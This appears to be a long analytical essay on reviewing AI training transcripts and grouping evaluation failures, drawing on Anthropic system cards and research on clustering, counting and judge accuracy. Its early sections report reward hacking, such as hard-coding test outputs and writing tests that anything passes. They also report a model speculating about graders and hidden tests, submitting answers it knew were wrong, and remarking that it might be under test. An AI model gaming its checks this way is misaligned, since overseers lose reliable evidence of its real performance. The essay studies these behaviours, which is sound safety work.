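The account of the review doesn't give the number of transcripts in the sample, the categories the tools produced, or the share of transcripts with either problem, so it shows that these behaviours occurred but not how common they were. To measure rates, Anthropic used classifiers with fixed definitions and found reward hacking in 15% of Opus 4's attempts in one training environment and 2% in another. With differences that large, a category's frequency in a mixed sample depends heavily on which environments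 the transcripts come from.

Anthropic also built a set of deliberately impossible coding tasks, for instance ones with a bug in a test. Opus 4 hacked 51% of them. When the prompt asked the model to report unreasonable tasks and not to write code for specific test cases, the rate fell to 19%. Anthropic originally published the 19% figure as 5% and later corrected an error. The same card sorts the hacks into broad kinds, including code that returns the expected test values, tests so permissive that nearly anything passes, and code that checks which test is running. It gives an example of each kind but no counts, so readers can't tell which was most common.

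### Speculation about graders in Claude Opus 4.8

A year later, Anthropic carried out a larger and more systematic review for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, published in May. Staff sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Recursive summarization tools running Claude Opus 4.7 condensed the transcripts and scored each summary for how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers read the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

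The most notable finding was that Opus 4.8's reasoning mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than Anthropic had seen in earlier models. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in its reasoning about how to satisfy a grader in a way that departed from the task's stated aim. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other episodes it worked out the scoring formula from a published baseline score and optimised its answer for that formula, or presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. It also speculated that a task "might be a trap". Anthropic considers the trend concerning because it may suggest that the model prioritises appearing to succeed over actually succeeding.

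This would have been difficult to find by hand. A person reading 500 random transcripts would have had only about a 40% chance of seeing even one such episode, and a single episode wouldn't have looked like a pattern. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 300,000 contains 300 episodes, enough for the researchers to distinguish several forms of the behaviour.

The evidence for an increase is weaker than the evidence that the behaviour exists. Anthropic compares Opus 4.8 with what it had "anecdotally found in prior models", not with an earlier rate from the same tools. It also isn't clear from the account of the review whether staff got the 0.1% figure from the scores, a separate search or an estimate based on the transcripts they read.

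The review has no recall figure either. The scores apply to the summaries, so a transcript can only score highly if its summary mentions the concerning part. Speculation about a hidden test may take up one sentence in a very long transcript, and if the summary left it out, the transcript would get a low score and probably nobody would open it. If the tools found only half of the real cases and reported no false ones, the true rate would be about 0.2%. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity also suggested that in a "small but nonnegligible fraction" of episodes the model reasoned similarly without writing it down, so no summary of the text could have included it.

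Omissions matter even more for what the review did not find. Anthropic reports no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising behaviour that wasn't at least roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. Because the review covered several hundred thousand transcripts, this is meaningful evidence against obvious and frequent misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence against behaviour that a summary would tend to leave out, because the results would look the same whether that behaviour was missed or never occurred.

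Reviewers also saw several problems known from earlier models. Opus 4.8 recovered reference solutions from places such as a project's version history, silently reinterpreted problems that seemed to contain typos, and invented missing inputs without pointing out the discrepancy. In some transcripts it retried a failed action many times, or wavered in its reasoning between interpretations for a long time before settling on one. Anthropic doesn't report how often any of these problems occurred.

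### Did the speculation affect what the model did?

Anthropic concluded that the speculation about graders did not lead to more unwanted behaviour. Much of its behavioural evidence comes from an automated audit. An investigator model tests Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 simulated investigations, and a judge scores each one on several dozen predetermined dimensions, such as fraud or misleading the user. Anthropic then combines the scores by ordinary averaging, so it can compare models on the same dimensions. A behaviour without its own dimension might not show up in the averages.

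Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, access to many of its internal chat channels and asked it to compare a near-final draft of the assessment with the staff's discussions. The model described the draft as broadly accurate, but recommended acknowledging more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process, which was the worry raised by the grader speculation found in the training review. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be ideal.

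When the model wasn't instructed to avoid discussions of previous reviews during this check, it found its own review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and wrote something very similar. Evaluators could have the same problem if they rerun a grouping step with an earlier report in the prompt. If the model returns a similar list of categories, the failures might not have changed, or the model might have copied the earlier list.

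### Later releases

Training data reviews have become a regular feature of Anthropic's releases. They have their own sections in system cards such as the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) that it broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks had appeared in Opus 4's training by accident, but the alignment tests now include them deliberately, and evaluators know in advance that an honest answer has to mention the problem. The company acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

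According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic based its risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, partly on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and research on the model's internals. Both Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the version with stricter safeguards, remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Better summaries of test transcripts won't solve this problem, because the transcripts only record what the model did when it may have suspected a test.

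Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on evaluations of the offline monitors that check internal use of its models, and another on monitoring during training. Results for a monitor that looks for incidents one by one don't carry over to a recursive summary, because the monitor can succeed by flagging the right transcript, whereas the summary also has to preserve the incident through each round of condensing.

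### The screen for apparent distress

Anthropic's most detailed published figures for a grouping step come from the welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 in its 2025 system card. Anthropic looked for behaviour that might matter if the model had experiences. It stresses that it doesn't know whether the model has any, or whether the model's expressions of emotion are connected to them.

Anthropic staff sampled 250,000 transcripts from early testing of an intermediate version of Opus 4 with real users. They used Clio to screen each conversation for signs of distress or happiness, which flagged 1,382 conversations (0.55%) for distress and 1,787 (0.71%) for happiness. Clio then clustered the flagged conversations by the apparent cause of the emotion, and another Claude model named and described the clusters. Because Clio is designed to preserve privacy, the analysts probably worked mainly from the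 clusters rather than the conversations.

The two figures aren't directly comparable because the distress screen accepted "any signs" of distress, while the happiness screen required signs of extreme happiness or joy. More conversations still passed the happiness screen, so using the same threshold for both would probably have widened the gap.

The card describes three example clusters for each emotion and gives their shares. The numbers of conversations in the table below were calculated from those shares.

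| Example cluster (shortened) | Emotion | Share of conversations with that emotion | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated failure at technical analysis | Distress | 3.33% | 46 |
| Repeated prompts for unethical content | Distress | 3.98% | 55 |
| Trouble with self-understanding and system limits | Distress | 2.24% | 31 |
| Technical troubleshooting | Happiness | 2.24% | 40 |
| Writing fiction together | Happiness | 2.57% | 46 |
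| Philosophical exploration of consciousness | Happiness | 3.87% | 69 |

The three distress clusters contain 132 conversations, less than a tenth of those that passed the screen. Anthropic reports that repeated requests for harmful, unethical or graphic content were the most common cause of distress. The example cluster for these requests has only 55 conversations, so Anthropic presumably combined several clusters, but the written results don't include a total. Failed technical tasks were another common cause, often when the user was also growing more frustrated.

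Anthropic did not publish the screen's precision or recall. Because the signal is so rare, even a low error rate would matter. If the screen wrongly passed one ordinary conversation in a thousand, about 250 of the 1,382 conversations, or nearly a fifth, would be false positives. Those errors could also form their own cluster, since a cluster of 31 to 55 conversations is small enough to come from one systematic misreading.

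The cluster descriptions are less careful than Anthropic's own text. The screen looked for expressions of distress, but according to the first description the assistant "experienced significant distress", and the third mentions "complex internal struggles". The second covers refusals and ethical safeguards without mentioning distress, so a reader can't tell how these conversations differ from ordinary refusals. Anthropic's commentary explains that persistent requests seemed to turn standard refusals into expressions of distress.

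In its overview of the findings, Anthropic writes that these expressions follow predictable patterns "with clear causal factors". The clusters alone can't establish that, because they show which situations came up in conversations with apparent distress, but not how often the same situations came up in the 248,618 conversations that did not pass the distress screen. Users may often have pressed for harmful content without the model showing apparent distress.

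A separate experiment in the same card does include this kind of comparison. Anthropic created 850 simulated users in 18 categories and gave Opus 4 the ability to end the conversation. Opus 4 ended conversations most often with users who asked for harmful or sexual content or help with violating someone's privacy, and least often in common uses such as coding. The result supports the finding about harmful requests, although ending a conversation isn't the same as expressing distress. It offers less support for the cluster on self-understanding.

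## Can a model group and count hundreds of judgements correctly?

Anthropic's system cards give no figures for how accurately its tools grouped the transcripts. Other researchers have measured grouping, and their results depend on which step they tested. A model asked for categories and counts must form the categories, label each judgement with one of them, and count the judgements in each. Recent models label well when they have a fixed list of categories. The categories they form often differ from a person's, though that isn't always a mistake. Their counts become unreliable once a list reaches several hundred texts, while ordinary code counts the same labels without error.

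### The adjusted Rand index

Researchers usually score a model's grouping by comparing it with a person's. The two may use different names and different numbers of categories, so the comparison works with pairs of judgements. It checks whether the model keeps together the pairs that the person keeps together. Some pairs will match by luck, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

ARI = (S − PM/T) / ((P + M)/2 − PM/T)

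S is the number of pairs of judgements that the person and the model both put in the same category. P is the number of pairs that the person puts together, M is the number that the model puts together, and T is the number of all possible pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n judgements. PM/T is the average value S would have if the judgements were assigned at random to categories of the same sizes. The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

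In an example with six judgements, a person puts 1, 2 and 3 under "ran out of steps" and 4, 5 and 6 under "wrong file". The model does the same, except that it wrongly puts 3 under "wrong file". Of the 15 possible pairs, the person groups 3 + 3 = 6 together and the model groups 1 + 6 = 7. They share four pairs (1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6), compared with 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 expected by chance. The ARI is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32, where 6.5 is the average of 6 and 7. A perfect match would score 1, so in a set this small, one misplaced judgement lowers the score by about two thirds.

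In large sets, the ARI depends mostly on the largest categories, because they contain most of the pairs. If, in the earlier example of 1,000 judgements, the model files the three deleted logs under "wrong file" and gets everything else right, the ARI is 0.997. If it instead keeps all four kinds of failure separate but splits the 600 step-limit failures evenly into agents that kept repeating the same steps and agents that worked too slowly, the ARI is only 0.62. Many evaluators would prefer the second grouping. A high ARI therefore doesn't show that rare failures have kept their own category, and a good grouping can still have a low ARI.

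### Tests on real and synthetic failures

Chirkova and colleagues used the ARI to compare their cumulative method, which places one judgement at a time, with a single prompt containing the whole list. In the single prompt, they asked the model for categories, a count for each, and the ID of every member.

The researchers tested both methods on real and synthetic data. The real data was 297 failed answers from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, school mathematics and pizza orders. The researchers wrote down what was wrong with each answer and sorted these explanations into categories themselves. They skipped answers with more than one problem and limited how often the same issue could appear in a dataset. Each dataset had between 9 and 38 failures, so these are small tests. For the synthetic data, they chose a set of issues and had GPT-4o reword each one many times, producing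 lists of 100 to 1,000 judgements with a known correct grouping.

| Method | ARI on real failures | ARI on synthetic judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cumulative | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, cumulative | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one prompt | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, cumulative | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one prompt | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Best conventional algorithm | 0.05 | 0.49 |

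With one prompt, GPT-4o's ARI averaged 0.63, but it fell from 1 on 100 synthetic judgements to 0.05 on 1,000, which is barely better than chance. The paper doesn't explain whether GPT-4o grouped the judgements incorrectly or made mistakes copying out 1,000 IDs. The cumulative method was much less affected by the length of the list.

Gemini did better with one prompt than with the cumulative method, averaging 0.83 on the synthetic data, so it probably handled the longer lists much better. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, failed almost completely with one prompt but reached 0.50 when it classified one case at a time. The best design depends on the model. An evaluator using a single prompt should test it on a list as long as the real one, because a perfect score on 100 judgements would have been misleading for GPT-4o.

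### Why was agreement on real failures so low?

No method scored above 0.17 on the real failures. Most differences between the language models were no larger than the variation in the results, about 0.05 either way.

Some of the disagreement comes from the per-item step. Every method grouped GPT-4o's judgements rather than the annotators' explanations, and only 66% of those judgements matched what the annotator had written. Even a perfect grouping step would put many of the mismatched judgements in the wrong category. In two question-answering datasets, on lifestyle and writing, only 19% and 31% of the judgements matched, and the ARI was 0.00 for both. But wrong judgements can't be the main explanation in school mathematics, where 88% matched and the ARI was still only 0.04. That dataset had just 17 failures, so a few different choices could change the score a lot.

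Another reason is that real failures can be sorted in more than one sensible way. One person might group mathematical errors by the kind of mistake, and another by the step where the solution went wrong. Chirkova and colleagues also point to this subjectivity. Scores were much higher on the synthetic judgements, which avoided the problem because each was a rewording of one known issue.

The paper doesn't report how well two people agree when they sort the same failures independently, which would show how much of the gap is subjective. A model at 0.17 would be almost as good as a second person if two people agreed with each other at 0.2, but poor if they agreed at 0.7.

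The category descriptions suggest that the disagreement went beyond a few borderline cases. The researchers paired each model category with the closest human-written category and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether the two described the same problem. A consistency score of 1 would mean that every pair matched. On real data, GPT-4o scored 0.33 with the cumulative method and 0.42 with one prompt.

Two reports can also look similar but group different judgements together. For the biomedical questions, the annotator's largest category was "No verbatim match vs ground truth" and GPT-4o's was "Format Discrepancy Mismatch". One contained 12 judgements and the other 13, but GPT-4o's adjusted Rand index (ARI) on that dataset was only 0.08. Comparing category names and sizes is therefore a weak check unless the evaluator also compares which judgements each category contains.

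### Labelling with a fixed list

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now several generations old. In *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent systems that ran mainly on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They studied spreadsheets of text rather than evaluation results, but the task is much the same.

In their largest tests, the researchers supplied the categories, and the systems had to label 32,179 app reviews by sentiment, the same number by topic, and 6,628 customer feedback messages. The researchers' own tool, TADA-Agent, sends the model about 1,000 texts per call, and a program checks that the model returns exactly one label for each. TADA-Agent's labels matched the reference for 97% of the sentiments, 94% of the topics and 84% of the feedback messages. The reference was a majority vote over three rounds of labelling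 by strong models, so these figures measure agreement with other models rather than with people. On the feedback messages, pairs of rounds agreed only 76% of the time on average, so 84% is a good result.

Xie and colleagues also tested LOTUS, which makes a separate call for every text. It scored 95%, 88% and 71% on samples of the same data. The two tools differ in other ways, but large batches evidently didn't ruin the labels. An evaluator with 1,000 judgements and a settled list of categories may be able to assign them all in a few calls.

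The check for missing rows is essential. In a separate set of 40 tasks, mostly on tables of 200 rows, the researchers also tried a single plain prompt with no supporting program. On the tasks that required an answer for every row, the model left out between 461 and 643 rows per run. All 40 tables together had 7,890 rows, so at least 6% to 8% of the required answers were missing. A program can find the missing rows by comparing the input and output IDs, then send those texts back to the model.

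Labelling seems to improve with stronger models. On the synthetic data, GPT-4o was considerably better than Qwen-2.5-7B at assigning judgements to categories one at a time. The 2026 results suggest that labelling is now the easiest of the three jobs for a model when the categories are clear.

### Forming the categories

Inventing categories is harder than applying a given list, and the results are harder to score. Xie and colleagues gave the same data to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with and without the reference categories. With them, it correctly labelled 86% of the reviews by topic and 66% of the feedback messages. When it had to invent its own categories, the scores fell to 68% and 21%, even after the researchers matched its categories to the reference list as well as they could.

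In each run, between three and eight of Claude Code's categories had no counterpart in the reference. Most of these either merged topics at a different level of detail or were catch-alls. A different level of detail may suit the reader just as well, but a catch-all such as "other problems" usually loses information. The accuracy score penalises both. The 21% score therefore shows that two lists of categories for the same texts can be nearly incompatible, not that four fifths of Claude Code's list was wrong. TADA-Agent wasn't tested on this harder task, so there is no evidence that it would have done better.

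Another failure reported in the study was incoherent issue categories. These came from a conventional clustering method that grouped texts by shared words, not from a language model. They are a reason to be careful with keyword-based clustering, but they are little evidence of how well language models form groups.

Stronger models will probably write clearer categories with fewer duplicates. But even they will still need a prompt that states the report's purpose and the level of detail, because the right level depends on how the evaluator plans to use the report. A developer fixing a file tool might want five kinds of file error, while a manager might want one.

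### Counting over long inputs

The best-known test of counting is Oolong, from November 2025. Bertsch and colleagues took ten collections of short texts, such as text messages and news headlines, and joined the texts into inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Each text has a date and a user ID but no label. The model must count the texts with a label such as spam, find the most common label among a certain user's texts, or decide whether a label became more common after a given date. The researchers kept the labelling easy by removing texts that two fairly modest models both mislabelled. The earlier result with supplied labels showed that most of the difficulty lies in finding and adding up the cases.

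*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) reports the newest published scores, which are for GPT-5.4. The table gives scores out of 100. The lengths are approximate because the two papers used slightly different ones.

| Model | 10,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens | 320,000 tokens | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 | – | Bertsch and colleagues |
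| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 | – | Bertsch and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 72 | 60 | 56 | 48 | Sandlund |

All three models in the table get worse as the input grows. The shortest inputs hold roughly 100 to 200 texts, and those of 150,000 tokens typically hold a few thousand. The table doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5 on short inputs, because Sandlund generated new questions, asked only 30 at each length and ran GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort. Sandlund did not test models newer than GPT-5.4, which may do better.

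The scoring is also strict. For questions with a numerical answer, the score is 0.75 to the power of the error. If the right answer is 250, an answer of 247 earns 0.42 and an answer of 240 earns only 0.06. Either answer would be close enough for a failure report, so a score of 48 doesn't mean that half the counts would be useless. But an error of three would matter a great deal for a category with three members.

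Models lose some points because they return no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing for 45% of the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. GPT-5.2 has a lower overall score than GPT-5 largely because it attempted fewer questions, but an evaluator would rather see a refusal than a confident wrong count. Setting a higher reasoning effort isn't a reliable fix, since it helped the small model GPT-5 nano only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens.

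Input length is only part of the problem. Sandlund also tested GPT-5.4 on RULER, an older benchmark that mostly tests whether models can find facts in a long text. The model scored 95 out of 100 at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) reports a similar difference in open-weight models. Roig generated leases, sales reports and staff reviews from a database, so the correct answers were known. With 110 documents, GLM-4.5 correctly answered 94% of the questions about a single document and 95% of those that required counting, adding or comparing across documents. With 369 documents, it still got 95% of the single-document questions right, but only 69% of the others.

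The number of entries in a list can matter more than the number of tokens. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings and asked them to find the only five consecutive strings that were in alphabetical order. With a generous output limit, GPT-5.4 succeeded 92% of the time. When the researchers used shorter strings, fitting 60,000 into the same number of tokens, it succeeded 10% of the time. Shortening every judgement to a few words might therefore not make a long list much easier to check.

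They also scattered eight near-misses through the list, each with one pair of strings in the wrong order. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97% to 1% and GPT-5.4 from 62% to 0%, under a tighter output limit than before. When the near-misses were next to the target, both models recovered fully. The effect was much smaller with words from real documents, where Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. Many failures came from running out of output tokens, and the task involves neither categories nor counts. But finding three unusual judgements among hundreds of similar ones also requires checking every entry, and these results give little reason to trust a single prompt to do that.

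### Leaving the counting to code

In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model doesn't have to count. They used the Oolong data to write tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to handle a problem immediately because more than 100 users had reported an error. In one version the model read all the records, and in the other a program calculated the number and passed it to the model.

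Two open models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, got at most 31% and 43% of 174 tasks right when they read the records themselves, and 92% and 99% when they were given the number. The first two scores make the problem look worse than it is, because 80 of the tasks were too long for the set limit and counted as wrong. On the 94 that fitted, Qwen got at most 57% right from reading the records and Gemma 80%. Guessing would give about 50%, so Qwen did hardly better than chance.

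The supplied numbers were close estimates, designed for data too large to store in full. A computer can easily store a thousand judgements, so an evaluator can use exact counts. In a further test on 1,200 tasks, the two models wrote short Python programs to calculate the number, and both scored 100%. However, the programs could use the correct labels from the dataset, so the test covered only the counting.

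Code helps less when the labels are missing. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports GPT-5's scores on 199 Oolong questions, with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59% when it read the full input, 64% when it could pass parts of the input to further model calls, and 72% as a coding agent. An agent that writes code still has to label the texts, and its program will count wrong labels along with correct ones.

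Splitting up the input without code also has limits. Sandlund trained a small open model to divide a long document among copies of itself, each of which read at most 8,000 tokens. Each copy counted within its own part and passed its totals up to be combined. At 320,000 tokens, the model scored 47 out of 100, about the same as GPT-5.4 when given the whole document. But the copies still made mistakes in labelling and in combining the totals, and these added up as the document grew.

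Even when every label and count is correct, combining batches can give the wrong ranking if only the most common categories from each batch are kept. Xie and colleagues simulated this with 32,000 items in 20 categories, split into batches of 1,000, and kept the top five categories from each batch. When the categories around fifth place were similar in size, the combined result had the right top five in only 74% to 91% of trials. Keeping ten categories per batch raised this to at least 98.5%. An evaluator who already has a label for every judgement can avoid the problem by counting all the labels at once.

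A table listing the run number, task and category of each of the 1,000 judgements is enough. A database query can then count the distinct tasks in each category as well as the runs, which would show whether the 600 step-limit failures came from 30 tasks or from 200. The program should print these numbers in the report itself. In Song and colleagues' tests, Qwen chose the wrong answer in 7% of 3,969 tasks even when given the exact number, so a model that writes up correct counts may still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

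Stronger models will probably keep getting better at counting, but there is little reason to wait for them because a program already counts exactly. The remaining errors are in the labels. If a model labels 97% of the 1,000 judgements correctly, 30 end up in the wrong category, ten times the number of deleted logs.

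## What detail is lost between a judgement and its category?

A judgement can lose most of its useful detail even when it is put in the right category. The table below follows one of the three deleted-log runs from the earlier example through a typical pipeline. The run is invented, but published pipelines include all of these steps.

| Stage | What remains of the run |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent ran a clean-up script in the wrong folder and erased some test data. The script recorded the error in a log. The agent deleted the log, carried on and eventually ran out of steps. |
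| The judge picks one issue | The agent deleted a log that recorded its own error. |
| The judge shortens it to a sentence | "The agent deleted a log file it should have kept." |
| The grouping step merges similar judgements | The sentence joins others about misplaced and overwritten files. |
| The grouping step names the category | "Poor file management" |

The judge leaves out the erased test data when it picks one issue. The shortened sentence no longer connects the log with the agent's own error, and the category name doesn't mention any deletion.

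The grouping call never sees the transcript, so even a stronger model can't restore what the judge left out or notice that the judge was wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, demonstrated the same limit in a judge. He inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a small model only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because its input was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

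### One issue per run

Some judges are allowed to report only one problem per run. Chirkova and colleagues also ask that it be "clearly visible". Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ask for the first major error, reasoning that later mistakes often follow from it.

Failed runs often have no single cause. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that failed runs of research agents were much more likely than successful ones to contain several errors, sometimes five or more. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs because the failure built up gradually. A judge that has to name one issue will name one for these runs too, and the report will present it as the cause.

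Asking for a clearly visible issue probably also favours symptoms over causes. Rahman and colleagues used two model judges to separate mistakes that started a problem from those caused by an earlier mistake. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them started a problem, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. A report built from the most visible issues would therefore tend to rank bad commands first and understate the false assumptions behind them.

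### How often is the judgement wrong?

In the running example, every judgement was correct, but models are less accurate in practice. In Chirkova and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's explanations matched the annotators' own 66% of the time. That was typical of the strongest models of 2024 and 2025, which scored 65% to 69%, while the smallest model scored 31%. Scores may be lower on real data, because the study left out failures with several problems. The scores could also be off by several points, because another model decided whether two explanations matched, and it agreed with a person only 85% to 90% of the time on a small test set.

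Some of the mistakes were simple failures of logic. In one case, a program checked whether an answer contained the name "Cristiano Ronaldo" in Russian, but the answer gave it in English. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the answer, although extra text can't stop a program from finding a name. In another case, the question was ambiguous and had two reasonable answers, but GPT-4o reported only that the response lacked the expected term. Chirkova and colleagues call this oversimplification and found it especially when the cause was unexpected, such as an ambiguous question or a fault in the evaluation itself.

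A third case is harder to score. The annotator wrote that an answer had stopped early because it reached the maximum length, while GPT-4o called it an incomplete overview. Both descriptions are true, but an evaluator reading the annotator's would know to raise the length limit, while GPT-4o's suggests that the model gives poor answers. If 50 judgements are simplified in the same way, the grouping step will put them in a category called something like "incomplete answers", which will have the correct count but suggest the wrong fix.

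Later figures depend heavily on the test. In Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), a vendor's test of its own methods, human experts agreed with 88.5% of the places where the judge flagged an error, but with only 64.3% of its explanations. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that a second model accepted 91.1% of their judge's explanations. That model was shown each explanation and only had to decide whether it was correct, so a plausible but wrong explanation could pass more easily than in Chirkova and colleagues' comparison.

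Most studies from 2026 ask the judge to find the faulty step, which is stricter. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) used 311 runs of a text-game agent, each with 30 steps and one deliberately inserted error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 named the right step in 56% to 59% of the runs. Without the agent's written reasoning, their accuracy fell to between 11% and 15%, so an evaluator who removes the reasoning to save tokens may lose most of the evidence.

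Xu and Gao also fine-tuned two small models on these runs, and both scored almost 100%. But inserting the error also made the agent's written reasoning stop right after it, and the models had learned to rely on that. When the researchers added reasoning to the later steps, the scores fell by 31 to 99 points. A very high score on this kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can explain real failures.

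The results are worse on long runs with natural mistakes. Rahman and colleagues tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the first mistake in a run, as marked by people. The best judge found the exact step in 27% of the failed software engineering runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. The best score on much shorter science runs was 63%. When answers within three steps counted as correct, the best scores on the two longer kinds of run rose to about half.

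Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, located failures by measurement instead of human labels. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent many times from different points in each run, and recorded how often it succeeded. If a step caused the failure, the success rate should drop at that step. Four judges, including GPT-6 Astra, gave 188 answers, and only 7 of those answers picked the step with the largest drop. The rate did not drop at all at 66% of the steps the judges marked.

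The judges are probably better than these numbers suggest. Many of the comparisons used only about 16 restarts on each side of a step, so they could miss a small drop. A step can also be a real mistake without being decisive, if the agent usually recovers from it. A human annotator had similar trouble, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Still, the results include recent models, and in them the mistake that looks bad in a transcript is often not the one that made the agent fail.

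It isn't clear whether judges tend to pick a step later than the true one. *TrajAudit* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing coding agents, reports that 81% of the tool's wrong answers came after the true step, by an average of 14.5 steps. The tool did worst when the error was implicit in an early plan. In Shen and colleagues' data, the judges' answers came both before and after the drop. Judges also disagree with each other. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agreed on the step that caused the failure in 766 of 1,496 failed runs, or about half.

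The exact step where a run went wrong matters less for grouping than for debugging. A judge that places the error three steps too late may still describe the right cause, and the judgement will then end up in a sensible category. But if the agent misread the instructions at the start and the judge reports the failed test at the end, the run will be grouped with other failed tests. If a third of the 1,000 judgements in the running example were wrong, the grouping step would sort more than 300 wrong judgements into categories in the same way as the correct ones.

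### Shortening the judgement

Judges often write much more than they pass on. Chirkova and colleagues' judge writes a detailed analysis but passes on only a one- or two-sentence summary. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' judge lists what a correct answer needed and checks the wrong answer against each point with a quotation. Only its short label reaches the grouping step.

Labels this short depend on the wording of the prompt. The same study ran the judge with reworded prompts and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45% of the pairs, the two labels expressed the same idea, and in another 30% they differed only in how specific they were. In the remaining 25%, they named different errors. Some of those errors may have had two valid descriptions, but the grouping step cannot detect that two labels came from the same answer.

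Research on model-written summaries suggests which details models tend to drop. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The study counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped a quantity ("75% of patients" became "patients"), changed a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation not made in the original. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, while Claude models had the lowest rates. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model-written summaries as in summaries by human experts.

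Models told to avoid inaccuracies were, if anything, more likely to overgeneralise in their summaries than models given a plain request. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of overgeneralising by 76%. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports a related loss in very short summaries of scientific papers, where most models mentioned fewer specific entities, relative to length, than human writers did.

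The definition is rather strict, since a change of tense is often harmless, and the models are from early 2025 or before. Scientific abstracts also differ from agent transcripts. But the most common change, from a quantity to a general statement with no quantity, would do real damage in an evaluation. Suppose a judge finds that an agent edited the wrong file in two of its five edits, both times because two files had similar names. The summary "the agent edits the wrong file" leaves out the frequency and the condition, and a developer needs the condition to fix the problem. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) warns that different audiences can interpret such general statements differently, so an engineer and a manager might take different meanings from the report.

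### Merging and naming

Merging categories can lose useful detail even when most of the judgements are correct. GPT-4o explained 94% of the pizza-order failures correctly, but 12 of the 34 failures in the published report were grouped under "Entity Mislabeling", which combined "Wrong topping" with "Wrong variables". A wrong topping means that the model misread the order, while wrong variables are presumably errors in the names that the output format requires. A developer would fix these in different places, but the category's description mentions only "incorrect labeling of entities", which doesn't help to tell them apart.

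hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), a guide for developers by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, has two similar examples. If users keep complaining about "lag", a model may file the complaints under "performance issues", and the team may never learn that slow responses are a recurring problem. A model might also combine "app crashes after login" with "login takes too long" as "login issues", although one is a stability problem and the other is about speed. These are illustrations from practitioners, not measurements, but they fit the vague issue descriptions that some participants in CLEAR's user study complained about.

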